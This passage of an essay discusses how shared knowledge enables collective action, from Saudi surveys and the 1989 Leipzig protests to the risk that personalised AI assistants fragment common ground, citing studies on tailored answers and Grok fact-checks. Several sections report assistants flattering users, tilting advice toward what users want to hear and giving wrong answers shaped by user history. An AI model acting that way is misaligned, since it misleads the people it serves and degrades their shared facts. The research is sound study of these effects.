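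Uncertainty cannot explain the climate survey in the same way. If people had been pulled from 69% towards 50%, their average guess would have been between the two, but it was 43%. In the 11 countries where no more than half of the respondents were willing to pay, a pull towards 50% should have raised the guesses, yet on average they were still too low. The later guess of 44% by the husbands who saw no chart is also too low for a pull towards 50% to explain. More generally, Bursztyn and Yang found no sign that people are more accurate when the truth is near the middle of the scale, as they should be if uncertainty caused most of the error.

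It is harder to rule out that people overstate their own support. Respondents who say they would give up 1% of their income do not have to pay it. If only 43% would actually pay, respondents guessed other people's willingness correctly but overstated their own. When researchers let Americans divide a sum between themselves and a climate charity, those who had said yes gave the charity 43% more than those who had said no. This shows that people who say yes are more generous than people who say no, but not that 69% of the world would pay a monthly levy.

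In Saudi Arabia, the researchers checked whether men were giving the answer they thought the interviewers wanted. In a national online survey, they gave some men a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. Other men received the same list plus the statement about women's work. If the average count is 2 without that statement and 2.8 with it, 80% of men must agree with it, though nobody can tell which ones. This method put agreement at 80%, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

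The men were probably not hiding their opinions, but they gave up nothing by stating them. When registering their wives meant giving up $5, fewer than a quarter of the husbands who had not seen the chart did so. Some of the others may have had wives who did not want a new job, so this figure doesn't measure true support either.

The wording of the question also matters. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh. Like the husbands, the students underestimated support for women's employment, but the pattern differed markedly on questions about how a woman's job affects her family. A man can believe that women should be allowed to work and still think less of a neighbour whose wife works. A husband worried about his reputation needs to know whether other men would think less of him, but the main survey question measured only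 whether they believed women should be allowed to work.

### Ten people who want the same thing

Under a dictatorship, people may be afraid to answer even the first survey question truthfully. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. When people do this, their neighbours think they are contented and conclude that they had better pretend as well.

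When the far-right AfD did better in a German state election than the polls had predicted, people in other states became up to three percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it. Some may have supported the party all along and felt safer admitting it, while others may have been attracted by its success.

Kuran used preference falsification to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise, building on a kind of model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter had published in 1978. Suppose ten people all want their government gone. Each has a threshold, which is the number of other people she must see protesting before she joins in. (The global-game account of revolt derives such cut-offs from costs and private estimates, whereas here they are simply given.) Consider two groups with almost identical thresholds:

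- First group: 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9
- Second group: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

In the first group, the person with a threshold of 0 protests alone because everybody else needs to see at least two protesters before joining. In the second group, one person is slightly braver and needs to see only one. Once she joins, there are two protesters, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins as well, and so on until all ten are protesting.

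If everyone answered honestly, a survey of what people wanted would find ten opponents of the government in each group. Someone watching the first group would see one eccentric and nine apparently loyal citizens, and would not know how close the group was to revolt. Its members wouldn't know either, because a person's threshold is even harder to observe than her opinion.

The model doesn't require pluralistic ignorance. The nine who stay at home in the first group could know that all ten want the government gone and still wait for others to move, because they join one at a time. If all ten arrived in the square together, each would see nine others, which is enough for even the most timid to stay. A well-known meeting time and place could therefore start a revolt without making anyone braver.

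### Mondays in Leipzig

Opponents of the East German government had such a time and place. According to the City of Leipzig's *The Peaceful Revolution*, people had been praying for peace and human rights at the Church of St Nicholas since 1982, and from the autumn of 1988 more and more gathered in its courtyard every Monday. On 25 September 1989, police blocked the roads to the market after the prayers, so the crowd set off along the ring road. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* puts the crowd at about 5,000 and says that the police, evidently surprised, did not intervene.

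Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, counts demonstrations in Leipzig on 13 consecutive Mondays from 25 September to 18 December 1989, with a peak of more than 300,000 people on 6 November, three days before the Berlin Wall fell. Other estimates suggest how fast the crowds grew: about 50,000 (Los Angeles Times, 1989) or 70,000 (Kudascheff, 2014, *A milestone for freedom*) on 9 October, 120,000 on 16 October (European History Online, *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989*), and 250,000 on 23 October (German History in Documents and Images, *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*).

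A larger version of the second group of ten would produce this kind of growth, with each Monday's crowd bringing out people who had needed to see one that size. News coverage may also have helped, because anyone who watched the television report of the 16 October march could guess that much of the country had seen it. The Los Angeles Times noted that the state news agency and the main television news both broke with tradition by reporting that march.

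In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994), Lohmann argues instead that the crowds publicly revealed hidden information about how bad the regime was. People who knew only of their own bad experiences could infer from a large turnout that many others had had them too. On this account, a demonstration matters to the extent that it is larger than people expected, and moderates are more convincing than extremists, who would have protested anyway. A crowd of 70,000 when people expected 20,000 therefore reveals more than a fully expected crowd of 250,000. This could explain why the demonstrations, which continued in five cycles until 1991, slowly died out once they had little left to reveal.

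In Kuran's account, people already knew what they thought of the regime and learned that it was safe to show it. In Lohmann's, they also learned something about the regime itself. The turnout figures fit both accounts, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that protesting became less dangerous. The police stood aside on 9 October and again a week later, and the party leader, Erich Honecker, resigned on 18 October. Someone who had never thought about her neighbours' opinions could have decided to march only because the danger had fallen.

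The main survey of participants came too late to settle why people had protested. Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern organised a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990 and found that many believed their own participation had made a difference. They concluded that people had protested because they overestimated their influence. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, and might have answered quite differently if the protests had failed.

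She also showed with a small model that people can have good reason to protest without overestimating anything. Three out of ten people must protest to bring down a regime, and everyone gains 1 if it falls. Each person knows only her own loss from protesting, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Her protest decides the outcome only if exactly two of the others protest, so she joins if her loss is below the probability that exactly two do. Three patterns of behaviour are self-sustaining. In the first, nobody protests because nobody expects anyone else to. In the second, people protest if their loss is below 0.036, and the revolt succeeds about once in 200 tries. In the third, the cut-off is 0.28 and the revolt succeeds 57% of the time.

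If everyone overestimated their chance of being decisive by a tenth, the highest cut-off would rise only to 0.30, and the middle one would fall. In this model, what people expect of one another therefore matters far more than slightly overestimating their own importance. Opp replied that the protesters really had overestimated their chances of success, and that survey answers are better evidence of their attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. Lohmann concedes that turnout in the hundreds of thousands is a challenge for models like hers, because one person hardly ever decides the outcome in a crowd of that size.

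### Revolts that nobody writes about

Historians study Leipzig because the revolt succeeded, which makes hidden discontent look like a better predictor of revolt than it is. In a model with many groups of ten people, everyone wants their government gone, and each person's threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before they join, is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9. All ten end up protesting in about 24% of the groups. In about 35%, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody protests, and in the rest the protest stops partway. Hidden discontent is equally widespread in every group, but a historian who studied only the groups where all ten protested would find it before every revolt and might conclude that it causes governments to fall.

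In June 1953, according to Lohmann, 500,000 people took part in a mass revolt in East Germany, more than marched in Leipzig on any Monday in 1989, though they were spread across the country. Soviet tanks crushed the revolt, and there were no more mass demonstrations until 1989. Those who took part had seen that they were not alone, but they had also seen what happened to protesters.

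## How accurate personalised answers could remove common ground: arguments and models

The crowds in Leipzig could see how many people shared their discontent, but a person who asks an AI assistant about the news reads the answer alone. A personalised assistant adapts its answers to a user's history, stated views or inferred traits, so two neighbours who ask the same question may read different answers. Both could become better informed about a decision but less able to make it together.

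### Two true answers about a flood wall

Suppose Ruth and Omar's town is about to vote on a flood wall. The wall would cut the annual chance of the river flooding their street from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200. It would also add £90 a year to each household's council tax and close the riverside path for two years. Ruth stores goods for her shop in her basement, so her assistant explains the flood risk and how the wall might affect her insurance. Omar lives on a small pension and walks his dog by the river, so his assistant explains the tax rise and the path closure. Both answers are true, and each probably helps its reader more than a standard leaflet would.

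Five things about these answers could reduce what Ruth and Omar have in common.

| Step | Example | Effect on beliefs about the wall | Effect on beliefs about each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of facts | Ruth reads about the risk, Omar about the tax | They overlap less | Each may wrongly assume that the other read the same facts |
| Wording and emphasis | Ruth reads that there is a 64% chance of a flood within 20 years, Omar that 19 years in 20 are dry | None if both can do the arithmetic; otherwise they may drift apart | They may not notice that they know the same fact |
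| Timing | Ruth asks in March, Omar on the eve of the vote | They differ until Omar asks | Neither knows when the other asked |
| Private delivery | Each reads alone | None | Neither sees the other reading |
| Hidden tailoring | Neither can look up the other's answer | None | Ruth can't tell what Omar learned, even if she knows that he asked |

The choice of facts is the largest source of difference between their first-order beliefs. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that details about a user can change which topics an answer covers. If ten facts about the wall matter and each answer has room for four, two random selections would share only 1.6 facts on average. In a large town, probably no fact would reach everybody.

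A secret ballot might still work well, because each voter learns most about how the wall would affect her. The ballot goes wrong if an omitted fact would have changed her vote, as the tax might have changed Ruth's. Private delivery and hidden tailoring do no harm in a simple yes-or-no ballot, but they matter when people have to act together, for example to unite behind one of two rival flood schemes.

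Suppose Ruth will campaign for the wall only if she thinks it at least two-thirds likely that Omar also knows about the flood risk. She can't tell whether assistants explain the risk to everyone or only to the fifth of residents who, like her, have asked about damp. The answer she received doesn't help her tell which, because she would have received it either way. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, the chance that Omar has read about the risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%, so she doesn't campaign. If she had seen the figures on the front page of a newspaper that Omar also reads, she could have been almost sure that he knew.

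Omar himself may not know why his answer left out the flood risk. Free Systems, in *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, argues that AI companies should let users openly choose a political slant instead of relying too much on personalising answers without telling them. If Omar had chosen a slant and told Ruth about it, she could at least have guessed what he had read.

### From one audience to millions

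Readers of a newspaper's front page get the same facts in the same words on the same morning, and they know that others are reading it too. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) describes a shift from the cohesive public sphere of mass media to the fragmented one of social media, and now possibly to an echo chamber for each person. On this view, AI assistants continue a change that search engines and social media began.

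In their lesson *Your Own Private Truman Show*, Bergstrom and West expect personalised AI systems to find information that fits a user's interests, beliefs and values, and to repackage it for her alone. Such systems would agree with her when she was wrong and feed her suspicions. People now live in several competing filter bubbles, but each person would then have a private one, designed around what companies wanted from her. Bergstrom and West conclude that without a collective understanding of the world, society would be "utterly incapable of making fruitful collective decisions".

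They acknowledge that personalised AI might never become popular. Their warning also combines two dangers, since some of the content they describe is false or flattering, while Ruth and Omar's answers merely differ from each other. "Utterly incapable" is too strong, because a run-off election can unite a divided majority, and a petition that is void unless enough people sign it can attract signers who know nothing about one another.

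Relying on one shared source also has costs, as in the example of the city with the misleading leaflet. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues compare a single global AI system that pools people's beliefs with several local or specialised ones. In their model, when the global system replaces the specialised ones, people learn less well about at least one aspect of the world.

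### A simulation of how common ground forms

*An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) simulates how common ground forms and breaks up, which Bergstrom and West do not model. In the simulation, 500 people talk in pairs and choose among rival items such as slang terms. Their network consists of close-knit groups with a few links between them. For each term, a person has a level of certainty, from −1 to +1, that other people know it.

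At each step, one person uses a term with a randomly chosen contact, usually a term she thinks is well known. The contact accepts or rejects it, and is more likely to accept if he thinks it is well known too. Suppose both have a certainty of 0.5. He accepts with a probability of 92%. Her certainty rises to 0.6 if she sees him accept and falls to 0.2 if she sees him reject the term. Sometimes his response never reaches her, and if she treats silence as neutral, her certainty falls to 0.4. The contact becomes more certain of a term he accepts and less certain of terms he hasn't just heard.

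In the face-to-face version, 10% of responses get lost and people treat silence as rejection. With two, four or eight rival terms, the whole population usually settled on one common ground, but with 16 terms it split into two clusters on average. In the online version, half of the responses get lost and people treat silence as neutral. The population then split into about two clusters when there were two terms, and about 12 clusters when there were 16.

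When half the responses were lost but people treated silence as rejection, they still settled on one common ground, because most terms quickly fell out of use. The worst results came when people treated silence as acceptance and had 8 or 16 terms to choose from. Common ground could then collapse completely, leaving more than 30% of people outside any cluster.

The online version resembles AI assistants only loosely, because it represents people writing to other people. Someone who tries out an idea on an assistant always gets a response, but that response gives her no direct information about her neighbours. If she takes the assistant's agreement as a sign that other people would agree, she is in much the same position as a person who treats silence as acceptance, which would suggest the worst outcome. But if assistants taught everybody the same few terms, there would be fewer rival terms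 and a single common ground would become more likely. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* (2026) warns that both could happen, with AI flattening public debate into artificial agreement while reinforcing each user's biases.

The terms in the simulation are neither true nor false, so it can't show whether people would lose track of facts they had all learned. It also leaves out announcements to the whole population, which Ye and colleagues describe as another way to create common ground.

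### An adviser that wants to please

Ruth's and Omar's assistants chose facts to suit their users' needs, but an assistant may also take account of what a user wants to hear. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI adviser that has more information than the user and whose objective combines accuracy with the user's perceived welfare, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

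In this example with invented figures, the flood risk is equally likely to be serious or minor, and Omar hopes it is minor because he doesn't want to pay for the wall. An adviser optimised only for accuracy would describe the risk correctly 90% of the time either way. An adviser optimised also to please Omar would describe a minor risk correctly just as often, but would call a serious risk serious only half the time. When this second adviser calls the risk minor, the chance that it is serious is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%. If Omar assumes the adviser is optimised only for accuracy, he thinks the chance is 10%.

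If Omar understands the tilt, he correctly puts the chance at 36%. He is no longer deceived, but he has learned less than he would have from an accurate adviser. The adviser has given half of the serious cases the same label as most of the minor ones, and he can't tell them apart by being sceptical. If he follows its advice, he will be right about the risk 70% of the time instead of 90%. Egorov and Sonin's sophisticated users likewise learn less because the adviser's messages depend less on the truth.

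Greater sophistication helps users interpret the advice they get, but it can make the advice itself worse. Users who already know more, however, receive more informative and less tilted advice. Egorov and Sonin also find that the distortion is milder when a person's wishes and beliefs agree, contrary to the usual picture of an echo chamber. It matters most when they conflict, as for a resident who dislikes the wall but suspects that the flood risk is serious.

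Advice tilted towards what the user wants to hear is also hard to pass on. If Omar tells Ruth that his assistant rated the risk as minor, she needs to know what he wanted to hear before she can judge how much weight to give that rating.

United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes another model, by Kartik Chandra and colleagues, in which an overly agreeable chatbot can lead even a perfect reasoner into delusion. But people's actual decisions may suffer less than these models suggest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) presents its evidence as a reason to worry less about agreeable AI confirming what people already believe. Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* describes simulated conversations in which chatbots that knew a user's politics still moved committed partisans away from extreme beliefs on average.

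### The stock of public knowledge

Personalised advice could also leave people with less knowledge to share. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, assume that a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how flood walls work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how deep one's basement is. A person who studies a question learns about both, and some of the general knowledge reaches other people. If an AI assistant tells her what to do in her situation, she studies less, and other people learn less from her. She doesn't consider this loss when deciding how much to study, because it falls on them.

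Let *X* be the precision of the general knowledge that everyone can draw on, *E* the amount that people's efforts add, and *D* a measure of how much the world changes between periods. The next period's stock, *X*′, is given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *E*) + *D*.

When *X* is small, people must add about *DX*² to keep it steady, so a stock one-tenth the size needs a hundredth as much added. But people study less when the stock is smaller, because knowing about one's own situation is worth little without general knowledge. How much less they study depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%.

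When the stock is small, effort is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is 2 and the stock falls to a tenth, effort also falls to a tenth, which is a slower fall than that in the need for upkeep, so the stock can recover. If the elasticity is 6, effort falls to a thousandth and the stock keeps shrinking. An elasticity of 4 separates the two cases.

Above that line, a society with moderately accurate AI can end up with either a large stock of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate AI raises the starting amount needed to keep a large stock, and beyond a certain accuracy the stock always disappears in the long run. Below the line, the stock does not collapse in this way, but more accurate AI still reduces it. With some further assumptions, welfare first rises and then falls as AI becomes more accurate, which is why the MIT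 Stone Center discusses a cap on accuracy. More effective pooling of what people learn always helps.

The model describes what people know but not what they know about one another. The stock is already public, so a silent town can't arise. The model therefore supports the claim that people depend on each other's learning, and adds to the earlier argument about free riding.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, consider the original model's weakest assumption to be that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI can also help people share what they learn, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

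In Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version, part of the stock of knowledge goes out of date each period, while people and AI both add to it. If 10% goes out of date and people add 10 units each period, the stock settles at 100. If AI halves what people add, it settles at 50, but if AI also adds 6 units each period, it settles at 110. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a similar possibility in an extension of their model, where a collapse leaves some general knowledge behind. Their main conclusions still hold unless AI's output perfectly substitutes for human effort.

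The original paper also does not measure the elasticity that determines whether a collapse can happen. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary, since doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect however good their AI assistants become. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has identical people in each period and no overlap between generations, and argues that changing this would alter its results about stability.

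The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite an estimate that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable platforms and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. Programmers may have taken their questions to private chats and company websites, in which case the knowledge has moved rather than disappeared. That would still reduce common ground, because programmers can see from a public discussion what others in their field have seen.

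Kallel and El Louadi also note that Socrates warned writing would make people forgetful, and that later inventions caused similar alarm. They accept that AI may be different because it can replace reasoning, whereas writing mainly stores its results. Past false alarms are a reason to be cautious about the prediction, but we can't infer from them how much people will keep learning when an assistant can reason for them.

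### Old newspapers, essential facts and better explanations

Even before AI, Ruth and Omar would have known some different things, since they might have read different newspapers and talked to different friends. Bergstrom and West themselves trace the loss of agreed facts to changes in American broadcasting, cable news and social media. The fair comparison is therefore with the media people would use today without assistants, not with the evening bulletin the whole country once watched. Still, Ruth could have bought Omar's newspaper to see what he was reading, and she has no similar way to see what his assistant tells him.

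Ruth can talk to Omar, though. Because their assistants chose different facts, the two of them together know more about the wall than either would have learned from one short answer. A conversation could give them both sets of facts and show each what the other knows. Conversation also seems to have spread the effects of the Mexican audit advertisements to areas that the campaign had skipped. The danger is greater among people who never talk to each other, or who consult their assistants instead of their neighbours.

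People may also need to agree on only a few facts. For the flood vote, these might be the date, the options, the cost and the size of the risk. If every assistant gave every resident these facts, and everyone knew this, the rest of each answer could differ without much harm. It would be enough for residents to be nearly certain that others had been told. If everyone knew that assistants explained the flood risk to 90% of residents, chosen independently, any two who had read about it would have common 0.9-belief in it. This is the same position Ruth and Omar were in when the clerk at the town hall wrote to them separately. Each could safely act, so private delivery alone doesn't prevent coordination.

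Tailored explanations could even create common ground that a public announcement would not. Suppose everyone knows that every household has received the same leaflet about the flood risk, but only half the residents understand it. A resident who understands it can be only 50% confident that her neighbour does too, which is below the two-thirds she needs. If personalised explanations helped 90% of residents understand the risk, and everyone knew that figure, she could act with confidence. She can't learn the figure from her own assistant's answers, but the whole town could learn it from a published test of what assistants tell different kinds of user.

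## What measurements of deployed AI assistants show

Researchers have begun to test what assistants tell different users, but most of the tests measure only whether the answers differ. Few measure whether users' beliefs overlap less afterward. Data on what users think other people were told are even harder to find, although Ruth's decision to campaign for the flood wall depended on what she thought others had been told.

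### The same question from different users

*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 language models, the systems behind AI assistants, for five facts on each of 15 politically relevant topics. It made each request 100 times, adding the profile of a different invented American each time. It scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for a perfect match. The models scored between 0.67 and 0.91, with an average of 0.86.

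These scores compare the overall meaning of two texts, so they don't measure how many facts two users would share. Two answers about a flood wall could score highly while giving different facts about it. Answers also vary by chance when the same person asks twice, so Banyas and colleagues ran a control in which a single invented person asked 100 times. They conclude that a user's profile can change the content of an answer as well as its style.

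Real accounts give a more direct test. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. They also gave the underlying models the same prompts without any user history. Asked to recommend five companies, the models without a history named Tesla 93% of the time, while the users' assistants named it 35% of the time. At those rates, two answers from models without a history would both include Tesla about 86% of the time, but answers from two users' assistants would both include it only about 12% of the time.

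As with recommendations, answers to two medical exam questions varied more across users' assistants than across the models without a history. On one question, different users' assistants gave all four possible answers. However, Wang and colleagues had picked questions on which the models' answers varied even without a history, so we can't infer how much answers to ordinary factual questions vary. The apps may also add their own instructions to every chat, in which case personal history explains only part of the difference.

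An assistant's answers can vary with the user's politics even when the user never names a party. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT users' opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, then asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the user with Republican opinions mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the user with Democratic opinions mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The study used only three accounts, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

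*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a memory profile of the user, its tendency to agree too readily rose by 45%. Models reflected a user's views more closely only when they could accurately infer those views from the conversations. A person who never discusses politics with her assistant may therefore get much the same political answers as anyone else.

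An assistant's accuracy can also depend on who the user appears to be. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 answered less accurately when the user's biography suggested little education, weak English or a home outside the United States. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that answers to questions with a single right answer could become less reliable when users first described themselves as, for example, a high-school student or a conspiracy theorist. They argue that an assistant may adapt its wording to the user but should give everyone the same facts.

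Such tests may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use, since few people describe themselves before asking a question. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) included statements such as "I am a Democrat" in its tests of 12 models, but its researchers did not expect real users to share such details this way. Companies have also released newer models since most of these studies. The evidence shows that assistants can give different users different content, but not how often two neighbours using current assistants would get different facts about the same local decision.

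### When a user's history makes an answer wrong

*When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examines a more harmful difference. A model may answer a factual question correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it, because it gives an answer that fits what the user said before. The paper calls this a personalisation-induced hallucination. Its benchmark, PFQABench, contains 1,000 questions linked to the histories of 500 users. Half the questions can be answered only with the user's history, and half have the same right answer for everyone.

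The researchers tested how such errors might affect learning by having small AI models play the users and larger ones teach them. They sampled 100 factual questions that the small model could not answer unaided. The small model talked to its teacher until it judged that it had learned enough, then answered. The small models' factual accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the teacher had a user's history than when it did not.

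This experiment tested the effect of inaccurate personalisation on simulated learners, and did not test how accurate answers affect people. A person might check a doubtful answer elsewhere or notice that it repeats her own mistake. She might also be more easily convinced than the small model, because the answer fits what she already thinks. The drop was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016), but the experiment included only eight pairings of teacher and learner, from two families of models.

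Sun and colleagues also reduced these errors while keeping personalisation. Their method uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether the history is likely to distort a fact, and if so, weakens or removes the history's influence. It would not have helped Ruth and Omar, because their assistants told them different but accurate things about the flood wall.

### Over 1.6 million requests for a fact-check

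On the social network X, a user who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, xAI's assistant, posts an answer below. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar bot. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025. If both bots give much the same verdicts as professional fact-checkers, people who ask them will tend to get the same facts.

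| Who rated the same posts | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| Grok and Perplexity | 52.6% |
| Grok and professional fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity and professional fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Professional fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

In 13.6% of cases, one bot rated a claim true and the other rated it false. In another third or so, they differed by less, as when one gave a mixed verdict and the other a clear one. *@Grok Is This True?* compared the bots with fact-checkers on only 100 posts. On these, the bots agreed with fact-checkers significantly less often than fact-checkers agreed with one another, though versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly did about as well as a fact-checker.

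Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite different figures from the same research, based on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok's apparent shortfall may therefore be small. Fact-checkers also disagree so often that no assistant could be expected to match all of them.

Much of the disagreement may be about which claims deserve a mixed verdict, since Grok and a Perplexity model usually agree when both reach a clear one. Wack and Warren asked the Perplexity model to judge posts that Grok had already rated. Among the posts it could settle, the model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

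That agreement is encouraging because people's choice of assistant can depend on their politics. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. But agreement between two systems doesn't show that either gives every user the same answer. Wack and Warren's sample contains 23,572 true-or-false verdicts on 19,042 posts, so Grok must have judged some posts more than once. Comparing its verdicts on those posts would show how often it gave people different answers about the same claim.

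### The case that chatbots could rebuild shared facts

In Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026), the journalist Eric Levitz thinks AI may partly reverse the fragmentation that cable television and the internet brought. In the 1960s, about 90% of Americans watching television on a given evening saw one of three networks' news programmes, which kept to a narrow range of opinion and relied heavily on official sources. Levitz cites evidence that language models converge on a common, largely accurate picture of reality and have talked users out of false beliefs. He also argues that AI companies, unlike social media companies, have a commercial reason to spread accurate information.

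*Are you there Grok?*, an essay in the online magazine The Argument, compares AI to the printing press, which spread dissent but also helped create standard languages and centralised states. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. They use much of the same training data, hire from the same small group of researchers, and train their models to favour mainstream expert opinion. The essay argues that chatbots' errors therefore tend towards the mainstream rather than the fringe.

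Both writers accept that a shared picture may be false. Levitz recalls that the old broadcasters' reliance on official sources helped the American government wage a war based on lies. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time when tested on ten falsehoods then circulating online. If the chatbots tend to repeat the same falsehoods, their users could be like the city's voters who all trusted one misleading leaflet.

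Brady and Finkel reject the hopeful view in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*. They argue that a company whose free product is funded by advertisers earns money by capturing users' attention. Such a company may profit from an assistant that people enjoy agreeing with, even if paying customers would prefer an accurate one.

The Argument's essay also considers an objection closer to the problem of common ground: people can ask the same few AI systems for the best case for opposite conclusions. It replies that the production of information is just as centralised when the outputs differ. But Ruth and Omar read only the outputs. A common source makes their facts more likely to be compatible, though they may still have learned different ones.

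### Public answers with small audiences

Most assistants answer in private, but other users can see Grok's replies on X, so in principle those replies could work a little like the mayor's reading in the square. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the first months after Grok joined the site and found that the typical reply got only 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. About four-fifths of the requests were replies inside existing conversations, where casual readers rarely see them. People usually asked several hours after a conversation began.

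A stranger who comes across Grok's reply can tell that the person who asked probably saw it too, but has no reason to think that most readers of the original post did. Bobek and colleagues suggest that Grok may work more as a private resource than as a public intervention. The data come from early 2025, when many people were trying Grok for the first time.

Community Notes, X's older fact-checking system, is more public. Volunteers write notes on posts, and a note appears beneath the post for everyone once enough raters with different rating histories find it helpful. Users had asked Grok to check all 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main sample, but only 3.3% of those posts displayed a note. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated the post true 51.4% of the time, but Community Notes can't display notes saying that a post is accurate.

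If people turn to Grok instead of Community Notes, they may replace corrections that a post's whole audience can see with answers that few people see. According to Indicator, a news site, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than the previous trend predicted in the three months after Grok's launch. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether Grok caused this. Bobek and colleagues found no sign that posts with more Grok requests were more or less likely to attract helpful notes, although Grok could still have reduced interest in Community Notes across the site.

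### Whether users' beliefs grow apart

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. The same verdict can therefore bring two people's beliefs closer together or leave them further apart, depending on whether both trust the source.

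Other studies show that people can read an accurate answer without learning from it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested the effects of indirect wording and of mixing disagreement with agreement. English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. Most of the ways models disagreed with a statement did not reliably convey that it was wrong. An older study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), raises a similar concern.

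Personalisation can bring people closer to the same facts, even when it gives them different answers. Bobek and colleagues cite experiments in which dialogues tailored to a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory substantially reduced that belief. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, however, cite research in which people who searched for information through a chatbot saw fewer opposing views and became more polarised, even when the underlying model was meant to be neutral.

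None of these studies measured how much the beliefs of people with personalised assistants overlap, and overlap can fall even as everyone becomes better informed. Suppose ten facts matter to a decision, and everyone in a town learns the same four from the local newspaper. If assistants instead teach each resident six of the ten at random, everyone knows more, but two residents share only 3.6 facts on average. A study that recorded only how many facts each person knew would show an improvement.

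Researchers could measure overlap by giving some people a standard answer about a real decision and others their own assistants' answers, then testing everyone on the same list of facts. They would need to report how many facts each pair of people both knew, as well as each person's score.

### What people think others were told

Wack and Warren come closest to asking people what an assistant tells others. They asked 1,000 American adults how often Grok rates the claims it checks as true. The median answer was in the 45% to 54% range, which includes the actual share of 51.4%, but a person with no idea might also choose the middle of the scale. The question was also about Grok's verdicts in general, so a resident could answer it correctly and still not know whether her neighbours had heard about the flood risk.

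Some people know little about how their own assistants use what they say. In a study of AI-assisted programming, *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), 15 of the 20 participants knew that ChatGPT could carry information from one conversation to another, but only 12 were familiar with features such as its memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 additions to ChatGPT's memory and found that users had not asked for more than 95% of them. Users who don't know what has shaped their own answers will find it hard to guess how other people's answers differ.

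None of these studies asked users how they thought other people's assistants had answered the same question. Adding one question to Wang and colleagues' design would provide a first measurement. After pasting in their assistant's answer, participants would guess what share of the other participants' answers mentioned a particular fact, and would earn a bonus for a good guess. The researchers could check the guesses because they would already have all the answers.

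A randomised experiment could then test whether those guesses affect cooperation. Suppose residents ask a research assistant about a proposed flood wall. Each resident is in one of four conditions, and the answers are true and equally long in all four.

| Answers | What residents learn about other people's answers |
|---|---|
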